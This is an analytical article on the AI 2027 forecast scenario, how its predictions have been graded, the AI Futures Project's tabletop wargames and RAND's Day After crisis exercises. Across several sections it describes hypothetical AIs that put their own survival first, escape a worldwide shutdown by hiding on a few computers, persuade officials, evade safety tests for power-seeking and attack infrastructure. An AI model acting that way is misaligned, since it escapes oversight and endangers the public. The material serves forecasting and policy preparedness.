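The AI's misalignment is a different sort of choice, because the whole plot depends on it. Alongside the story, the team published forecasts of computing power, security, when coding would be automated and how fast takeoff would be. For alignment, it had a list of goals that an AI might acquire, with arguments for each, but no way to calculate how likely the AI was to end up with a bad one. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked how the team had decided to make the AI misaligned, Lifland answered that misalignment was the team's median view when it started, and that such views are hard to change. The spreadsheets and graphs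 published with the story therefore support its dates much better than its ending.

### The company that was too hard to remove

*AI 2027* uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and imagines its competitors 3 to 9 months behind. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the best American companies were more like 0 to 2 months apart.

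When the team started in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed it would stay there. As publication approached, they could see the race tightening, but they kept a single leader because changing that would have meant revisions throughout the story. Lifland now thinks they could have foreseen the close race, since OpenAI's lead came mostly from using far more computing power before others did, and its rivals were catching up.

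OpenBrain's lead over its rivals affects much of the plot. The company can keep its best models to itself for months, whereas companies with close rivals would probably release theirs sooner. If several companies shared the lead, there would be more AIs, with a wider range of goals, and it would be harder for any one company to gather power. But the companies would be racing each other as well as China, so they might take more risks.

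The vote on slowing down would change most. In the story, one committee can decide because one company is in front. If three companies were within two months of each other, pausing OpenBrain would just put another company in the lead, so the government would have to stop all three. That would be much harder to arrange, and someone who learned about the problem from *AI 2027* might not realise how much having a single leader simplifies it.

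The misaligned AI's strategy also depends partly on this premise. It stays inside OpenBrain because it expects the company and then the government to start taking its advice, whereas outside it would have few computers and might get caught. Filan pointed out that staying is less attractive when three equally good AIs are advising the government. Lifland replied that officials might still settle on one favourite, and that a two-month lead could matter a great deal during a fast takeoff. If so, the real race could later resemble the story. Steven Veld, who worked with the team, has since written a scenario in which several superhuman AIs compete.

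### Arguments about the timelines model

The team's original forecast of when AI would automate coding relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The team extrapolated the trend in time horizons and separately estimated the horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers.

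The main dispute is about the shape of the trend. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its growth is exponential. If each doubling comes faster than the last, growth is superexponential, and the horizon can become infinite on a definite date. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

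6 + 6r + 6r² + … = 6 ÷ (1 − r) months.

With r = 0.9 that is five years, with r = 0.8 two and a half, and with r = 0.99 fifty, so a small disagreement about r can move the date by decades. The team's calculation mostly counts growth in computing power and better algorithms instead of months, but r has the same effect.

Lifland argues for superexponential growth on the grounds that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. He also thinks an AI needs fewer new skills to go from one-century tasks to five-century tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, because by then it can already plan and correct its mistakes. Both points are reasonable, but neither gives a date. When Filan asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 rather than 2053, Lifland agreed that this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation.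 He had set r mostly from his own intuitions about how hard the different jumps are. His original model put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on something slower. He now puts about 90% on superexponential growth.

In 2025, a blogger called titotal wrote a long critique of the model, especially its superexponential curve, and objected that people were basing important decisions on the model. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland replied that people can't avoid such decisions. Anyone choosing whether to go to law school relies on some belief about whether AI will make the degree worthless, even if they never put a number on it. This is true, but it only supports having an estimate, and titotal's complaint was about the quality of this one. Lifland didn't fully trust the model himself, and moved his own median for a superhuman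 coder from the model's December 2028 to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

The team had published a graph of the expected trend with an error in it. By February 2026, actual time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Readers could therefore conclude that progress was on schedule or about a third slower than forecast, depending on which line they used.

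Another complaint was about the title. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began, but it had moved later by publication. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. These are consistent because a forecast can peak in 2027 and still put most of its probability on later years. Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, commented on *my ai predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's much more modest list, that he agreed with most of it in the median case. He said *AI 2027* had been at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he had expected about a four-in-five chance that things would go more slowly.

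One reader raised a broader objection, that *AI 2027* is really two stories. AI improves steadily until early 2027 and then suddenly takes over most office work, so getting the first part right wouldn't show that the second will follow. *AI 2027* partly concedes this, saying that its forecast through 2026 is much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. The later forecast depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and evidence about that would tell readers more about the second part than another correctly predicted benchmark score.

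### What a pace of 65% means

The first outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was encouraging. It found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind. The scenario had come out at the beginning of April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of 83%. At that pace, events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen almost seven months late.

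In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo did the same calculation for all the numerical predictions they could grade. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The individual numerical predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. But 7 of the 15 were about computing power, so they sensibly averaged by category instead, which made their result look worse.

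The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. The story's leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation OpenAI did not reach until October. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, came out worst, at 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo explained that this was mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story. Uplift had since grown about as fast as expected.

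Dividing the time from April 2025 to a predicted event by the pace gives the adjusted time to that event, also counted from April 2025. In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, so it starts 21 months after April 2025 and ends after about 33.

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | 21 months: January 2027 | 33 months: end of 2027 |
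| 75% | 28 months: August 2027 | 44 months: late 2028 |
| 65% | 32 months: late 2027 | 51 months: mid-2029 |

The 65% row is Lifland and Kokotajlo's result from February. By July they had more data, and a preliminary analysis put the pace at about 75%.

The conversion assumes everything in the story slows down by the same factor. That is reasonable for data centres and revenue, but the takeoff depends on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and nobody had yet observed that loop at full strength. The authors also noted that companies couldn't keep increasing their computing power and staff so quickly. Allowing for this, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own forecasts were later still, with Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation in 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

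In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the next part of the story. It found that the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", had not. In that section China's leaders nationalise AI research and concentrate new chips at one enormous site, and the team thought it would have heard if this had happened. The story's estimate that China would be about six months behind the best American models was still close to the measured seven. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much attention the American public would pay to AI, which had hardly changed on the survey measure used. As in the 2021 story, the predictions about technology were more accurate than those about people's reactions to it.

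### The same year in a survey of forecasters

Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared a few of their results with a survey of forecasters' predictions about AI in 2025. Both sets of predictions were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by the summer, and the survey's respondents expected 88% by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* was more accurate than the survey about revenue. Its figure for OpenAI was about 10% too low, while the survey's respondents predicted only about half of what the leading AI companies earned in total.

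These comparisons are loose because the dates differ and one revenue figure is for a single company while the other is a sum. Two items are also far too few to establish who forecasts better. They do show that the story's predictions for 2025 weren't unusually extravagant, since it made the same mistake as other forecasters on the benchmark and a smaller one on revenue.

Unlike a story, the survey had a fixed list of questions, so nobody had to decide afterwards which sentences counted as predictions. The *AI 2027* team chose many of the measures, gathered the data and marked the results itself, though it published the spreadsheet. But the story covers things that no survey asked about, such as what a misaligned AI would do inside a company. Most of what people can score in *AI 2027* could have come from an ordinary survey.

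### From behind schedule to ahead of it

During 2026 the authors' forecasts moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Automated coding here means the point at which a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By August his median was November 2027, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would take until 2070 or later.

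For this update the team added a method that relies less on time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, so the gain over working without AI was 1. He thought this gain doubled every 5 months and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of about 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. But the surveys are self-reports. The staff estimated their uplift at about 4, far above the 1.04 to 1.2 that METR had found in a study, though METR thought its result was too low.

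Kokotajlo was struck that this method and two others, based on revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date, and that adjusting the *AI 2027* timeline to a 75% pace pointed to about the same period. This made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person had guessed the inputs to all three methods. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have been biased towards their existing views.

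Less than three months later they changed their minds again. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers with unusual access to the company estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the team calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That was five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February this measure had been the furthest behind it.

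The update now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and all its authors share this forecast. A superhuman AI researcher here is one that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

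Much depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. At the low end of METR's range, a similar calculation would mean that AI makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as they would without AI, and algorithms account for about half of all progress, so overall progress is about 1.25 times as fast. If the low estimate is right, Anthropic would be several months behind OpenBrain. Still, METR's central estimate is twice the historical rate, and outsiders have little better to go on.

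The team's own model also failed to predict the result. In August, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in half of those a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. But if the model was wrong about November, even the few runs that matched the figure may be wrong about later events. The update's simpler extrapolations avoid this problem and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues considered some explanations for the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

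The scenario held up better than the grading did. *AI 2027* described AI starting to speed up AI research well before 2027, and that appears to have happened. In February, a reader who relied on the 65% figure would have expected the takeoff to begin about a year later than in the story. The figure was a fair average of benchmarks, money, computing power and uplift, but only uplift directly measured the feedback loop, and it was the hardest to observe.

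Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also thinks many of them are reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He would accept only plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

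## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise

The AI Futures Project has turned *AI 2027* into a tabletop exercise. Players take over the story roughly where the group stops trusting its forecast, and decide what governments, companies and AIs do next. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run more than 30 of these games. Researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists have played.

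### How a game runs

The original version takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Its scenario begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, China has stolen a copy, and research is speeding up in both countries. The designers begin there because they consider it the last moment in their scenario that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They also doubt governments will intervene much before then. Afterwards, governments may consider extreme measures, which the players have to come up with.

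*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that opens in January 2028. Players represent the US government, the leading company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the result is uncertain. Neither description mentions scores or a technology tree like those in Intelligence Rising, so this exercise seems to depend more on the facilitator's judgement.

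In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. He sat opposite the players acting as the US president and his chief of staff, and next to a man who represented the entire AI safety community. The AI's abilities grew at the pace set by *AI 2027*. Adler first rolled dice to determine its values. The resulting character wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity.

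In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll near the end determines whether an AI is safe, and disaster follows automatically if it isn't. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, dice determine only the AI's goals. A person playing the AI then has to achieve those goals while other people try to stop that player, so if humanity loses, there is an account of how it happened that others can critique. But the designers still choose the odds that the AI is misaligned.

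Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would make better plans. The exercise can also overestimate an AI's abilities. When a player says that the AI hacks a power grid, the facilitator has to guess whether a system nobody has observed could do it, and may be too generous.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington in which the AI rebelled so openly that the players shut it down worldwide and unplugged all the servers. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players never played out their defeat. The result was decided by a discussion at the end, in which they largely agreed that the AI would find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone, a guess they could have made before the game started.

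The delay is more interesting because engineers can study how long it would take to find and switch off the world's large computers. The players had also unplugged every AI that might have competed with the escaped one, a mistake that is easy to overlook in a plan to just "shut it all down".

Most games end with someone building superintelligence, and a few escalate to a world war. Many end with one person taking over the world, according to the description of the Win-Win podcast episode *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*. Every game includes cyberattacks, and the opening premise is itself a successful cyberattack.

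One player compared the exercise with The Endgame, which *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes as a game for about 40 people over three rounds. The Endgame took 90 minutes and the AI Futures game more than six hours, but the player thought they had taught about the same amount. In both, the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised rulings, and the player wished the simulated world could respond accurately to an inventive strategy. The comparison is one person's impression, but it is plausible because players can learn a lot about each other's incentives in the first hour, and a longer game mostly adds events that require more improvised rulings.

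### A pause led by Washington or by Beijing

Thomas Kwa, who also made the case for glowfic, has played two versions of the exercise, each with a different government in the cautious role. In one, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players would expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", the AIs won easily, even though China was worried and competent and considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable.

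Kwa explains this in terms of bargaining. If the United States proposes a pause, China's alternative is to lose the race, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. If China proposes a pause, the United States can refuse and keep winning, at a risk its leaders are willing to take. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

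Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 if humans keep control and nothing if AIs take over. The chance of a takeover is 30% with a race and 10% with a pause. If they race and humans keep control, the United States gets 90 and China gets 10. On average, racing is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 to the United States and 0.7 × 10 = 7 to China. A pause that promises the United States x of the 100 is worth 0.9x to it and 0.9(100 − x) to China. The United States gains if x is above 70 and China gains if x is below about 92, so a wide range of deals would benefit both.

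If American leaders think there is no risk of a takeover either way, they compare x with 90, and only shares between 90 and 92 suit both sides. If they also see even a small disadvantage in waiting, no share suits both. China's caution can't compensate for this, because China has little else to offer.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone having played the games, and the results add little to it, because different people were playing and the AI's goals are drawn from a range of aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. If humans won half of all games whichever country led, a pair of games would still produce these results a quarter of the time. The games also can't be used to estimate how likely a government is to be cautious, because the designers assigned the caution.

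Kokotajlo agrees that China's position was rough, but thinks China could have played more boldly by pushing for a deal early, and would like to see whether it could win that way. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, so the defeat may be partly due to one player's choices and the late start. Replaying both versions with the same people, the same AI goals and an earlier start would help separate these explanations.

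The China game is more useful for showing why the safety tests failed than for its result. The AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' tests missed its desire for power because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. Kwa doesn't know of good tests for power-seeking or persuasion in real models, and anyone can check whether AI companies have them.

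In the exercise, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which suddenly made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the world has 30 months' worth of Taiwanese chips and loses 80% of them, one month's production rises from about 3% of the stock to 17% of what remains. This calculation holds whether or not the facilitator was right to let the missiles through.

### How many AIs are playing

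A reader of Kwa's account thought that a game with one to four AIs left out too much. Today a model's goals come largely from its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or customer gives it, so the same model can be thousands or millions of AIs with different goals.

Kokotajlo replied that the AIs wouldn't have equal power. In the game, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which had essentially the same instructions, made up 20% of all AIs at the start and a little over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The smaller factions could do little more than cause trouble or raise the alarm.

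Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares is a standard way to convert unequal shares into an effective number of factions. If one faction has 50% and four others have 10% each, the result is 1 ÷ (0.5² + 4 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.4, which fits Kokotajlo's range. If the largest has 20% and the next four share 70% equally, the result is about 6. So one to four factions is a fair simplification when one company is far ahead, but a rougher one when several are close.

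The game's design also makes each faction more united than it might really be. One person plays all the copies of an AI, so they coordinate perfectly and effortlessly. Real copies with the same instructions but different jobs might not. Kwa says the game did include a period when the public had access to the best models. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, but he thinks they could have if there had been a pause. Kokotajlo invited the reader to play and to design a variant, and a good first variant would have several people play copies of the same AI.

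### How persuasive the AIs are

In these games, AIs can take over by talking to people, even if they aren't superhuman at persuasion. According to Kwa, once AIs are good enough, everyone who matters needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs exploit any conflict between humans. Even an AI that follows its rules can become dangerous, because the people it influences may rewrite the rules to suit it. But Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

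The same assumption appears in the AI Futures Project's written scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), in which an escaped AI contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and offers to protect them from American domination. The scenario lists a larger role for persuasion as one of its differences from *AI 2027*.

How much this matters depends on the size of the effect, which the players and the facilitator have to guess. In an invented example, nine officials vote independently on whether to keep racing, each with a 40% chance of voting yes. The chance of a majority for racing is 27%. An AI that adds 1 percentage point to each official's chance raises this to 29%, while one that adds 20 points raises it to 73%. Real officials would also hear from opponents with AIs of their own, but a guess about persuasion can still decide how a game ends.

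The games may be more reliable when an AI openly makes its case than when it quietly steers a president for months, because players can hear an open argument and judge it for themselves. A scheming adviser could also choose which facts and options a leader sees, and the effect of that is much harder to act out in an afternoon.

The games are also biased toward players handing power to an AI. Someone playing the president doesn't have to live with the consequences, and giving in may make a better story than asking for a second opinion.

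The AI Futures Project proposes limiting AI persuasion but hasn't worked out the rule. Its *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, includes the question of how to distinguish helping people learn from convincing them that you are right.

### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends that other people test their policies in a similar way, by trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better and treating failure as a serious warning. Someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to say what America would do with a one-year lead. If a proposal relies on making companies legally liable for harm, its advocate has to picture a company that suspects its AI is misaligned and has a rival two months behind, and consider that the threat of a lawsuit may not make much difference to what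 the company does next.

The most convincing example comes from the group's own drafting. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform human programmers, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, and also changed its real policy priorities.

The group also asks whether a story is in equilibrium, meaning that no government or company is neglecting an action that would serve it better. It thinks the tabletop exercise helps with this because each player looks after one role's interests. That is an advantage over a single author, who has to keep track of everyone's. But players have only an afternoon to find the best strategy for a superpower, and Kokotajlo's view of how China played in Kwa's game suggests that they can miss it.

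A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that leaders such as Donald Trump don't reliably follow their country's interests. The reply was that a plan may depend on a leader acting irrationally, as long as its author says so and gives a reason to expect it. The group acknowledges other drawbacks, including that writing a detailed story can make its author overconfident. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is necessary but not enough to win the contract.

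In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that describes the policy it recommends rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side can inspect, make AI research public and let other companies and countries catch up. If the deal collapses, the computing power built since it began is destroyed, so neither side can use it to race ahead. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AIs are as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

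It isn't clear that the tabletop exercises shaped *Plan A*. The group credits them with informing *AI 2027* and its thinking in general, but its announcement of the plan doesn't mention them. Kwa's American-led game did use a similar scenario. The changes the group has explained came from elsewhere. The verification programme, for example, came from drafting. After publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that he may regret having nothing important happen before the deal with China, because strong American regulation would probably make such a deal easier to reach.

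In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the main premise that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test can't assume the political change a policy depends on. He is right that the story doesn't test whether a president would want the deal, but it can still test whether the deal would work if one did.

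The AI Futures Project gives something like *Plan A* a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse. That is hard to judge because, as the group itself notes, nobody has worked through rival plans, such as an indefinite halt or a single international project, in nearly as much detail.

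Even the date in the title was chosen partly to suit the story. Alexander says the final leap to superintelligence comes soon after 2040 in the scenario "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe.

### A version for animal advocates

Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the exercise to test whether the animal movement's strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. It first ran the original game unchanged to learn the mechanics, then wrote a new scenario and tried it at a conference. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the next version, which 19 leaders of the movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. The game had four rounds and took three hours. Its roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative-protein companies, advocates, funders and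 the media.

The game opened in January 2029, with China spreading AI-managed farms for caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. The US government banned cultivated meat in the first round. Advocates campaigned against the Chinese farms in Africa, but consumers preferred cheap and plentiful chicken. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture. The strike worked until the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI, which made the employees replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. By the last round the United States and China were close to world war.

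Sentient Futures concluded that conventional campaigns hadn't had time to work. That may also be true in a world with rapidly improving AI, but the game's four rounds would have left too little time for them anyway. Every run also ended in escalation between the United States and China, as one would expect from an adaptation of a game about their AI race. The organisers say that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals.

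They also thought events that had seemed outrageous in the game became more believable afterwards. A donor in the game had tried to assassinate the US president, and the day after the game someone killed the American political activist Charlie Kirk. But political assassinations happened before the game too, so the coincidence is only weak evidence that the game was accurate.

The players found some problems they could work on immediately. One player thought the animal groups had been "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had done proper strategic planning. In the game, several groups lost their tax-exempt status, and real charities can check how long they would survive without it. China's government in the game also tried to move people from pork to chicken, which needs less feed, but met resistance because of the country's attachment to pork. Replacing the meat from one pig takes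 dozens of chickens, so the players wondered whether animal advocates should encourage people to keep eating pork.

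## RAND's Day After exercises: officials facing an AI crisis

RAND, where Herman Kahn wrote his nuclear scenarios in the 1950s, now runs AI games called Day After exercises, which are much shorter than those run by the AI Futures Project or the designers of Intelligence Rising. Each exercise takes two hours and covers a single crisis rather than months or years of AI development. Players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Something alarming involving AI has just happened, and they have to recommend a response.

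### How a run works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions of 10 to 16 people who need no preparation. Participants play officials on a committee, which the facilitator chairs as national security adviser. Someone playing the treasury secretary represents the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. An expert briefs the committee, and its members ask questions and debate the options their staffs have given them. A second briefing then moves the story forward, usually to a worse situation, and the committee meets again.

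The designers write both briefings in advance, so the second contains the same news whatever the committee recommended after the first. This avoids a problem in Intelligence Rising, where the facilitators' own rulings produced some of the results. But a run can't show whether a recommendation would have worked, for example whether driverless cars would stop if the committee ordered them all off the road.

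The exercise produces a record of how people reason. Notetakers write down which questions the discussion depended on, which capabilities participants wished the government had, and which "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wanted. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs. The analysts include what a discussion implied as well as what people said outright, so some of the requests are partly the analysts' inferences. Because notetakers look for missing capabilities and plans, every exercise is likely to end with a list of them.

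### From nuclear weapons to computer networks

RAND developed the method for the US Air Force after the Cold War. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) gave teams scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, its allies or a nonaligned country, and asked them to work out a policy.

In the first half of 1995 RAND used the same method for "The Day After... in Cyberspace". According to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996), senior national security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies took part. They too had to advise the president.

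Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, conceded that the problem was hypothetical, since commercial developers might fix the weaknesses themselves. But they noticed that participants took the threat "far more seriously the more they learned about the subject" and debated it. Participants may have been learning about a real danger, but they may also have been responding to hours spent in a story where the danger had already arrived. The exercise had no comparison group to separate these explanations, and the same doubt applies to the AI version.

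### The Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first briefing, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents are responsible. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

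Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before it spread further. The United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

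They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker is either China or a rogue AI, and that the right response limits the damage to 10. Confronting China over something an AI did costs 100, because it could start a war. Asking China for help when China is the attacker costs 60. Taking only no-regret measures costs 30 either way. If p is the probability that an AI did it, the average costs are:

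- confronting China: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p
- working with China: 10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p
- no-regret measures only: 30

Confronting China is the best choice if p is below about 22%, and working with China is best if p is above 60%. In between, the committee should defend itself and keep investigating. Investigators can therefore be useful without reaching certainty, as long as they move p out of the middle range.

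Many participants thought the government's current capabilities were inadequate, and Smith and colleagues highlight three of their requests. Participants wanted experts who could quickly analyse an AI system and trace an attack, probably with help from AI companies. They wanted critical infrastructure with backups and secure communications. They also wanted a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

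In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI but wasn't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree. Some participants thought the public might have to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared civilians would wreck machines the country needed.

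### Which results came from the participants

Smith and colleagues made the rogue AI attack a premise of the scenario. They focused on a loss of control because the potential harm was so large, but admitted that it was unclear how such a loss might happen. Many participants said that responding effectively might be nearly impossible, but that was largely because the designers had written a scenario in which the agents had already spread through the world's computers.

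Even the interest in attribution, or working out who was responsible, came partly from the designers, who withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants to discuss it. The participants themselves explained why the answer mattered so much, and anyone can check their reasoning without believing in the scenario.

The most useful findings may be the gaps in what participants knew. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which infrastructure that was, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. Officials can investigate both problems now, whether or not they find the robot scenario plausible.

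According to the report, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth run had government experience, but only one of the 12 in the third did, and nine of the others were junior analysts. RAND also mostly invited people who worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it or were recommended by others in the field, whereas a real Principals Committee might include several people who had hardly thought about AI.

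Four runs are enough to show that some concerns are common. For example, every group wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. If only half of all such groups would raise this, the chance of all four doing so would be one in sixteen. But how often people raise a concern doesn't show how important it is. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to coordinate a response. If that group was right, most of the other plans would fail unless this problem was solved.

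Smith and colleagues sensibly propose running the scenario again with some of the requested capabilities already in place. If a committee that can trace the attack within hours still can't agree on a response, better attribution won't help as much as participants expected.

### Other crises, other requests

RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios by about October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, who describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". It has since run hundreds, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Two other published reports are *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which covers a race with China, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*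 (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members.

| Exercise | Runs | What the designers supplied | A leading request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Rapid analysis of AI systems and attacks |
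| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then a US company says it has AGI and asks for government support | Ways to judge claims about AI progress |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |
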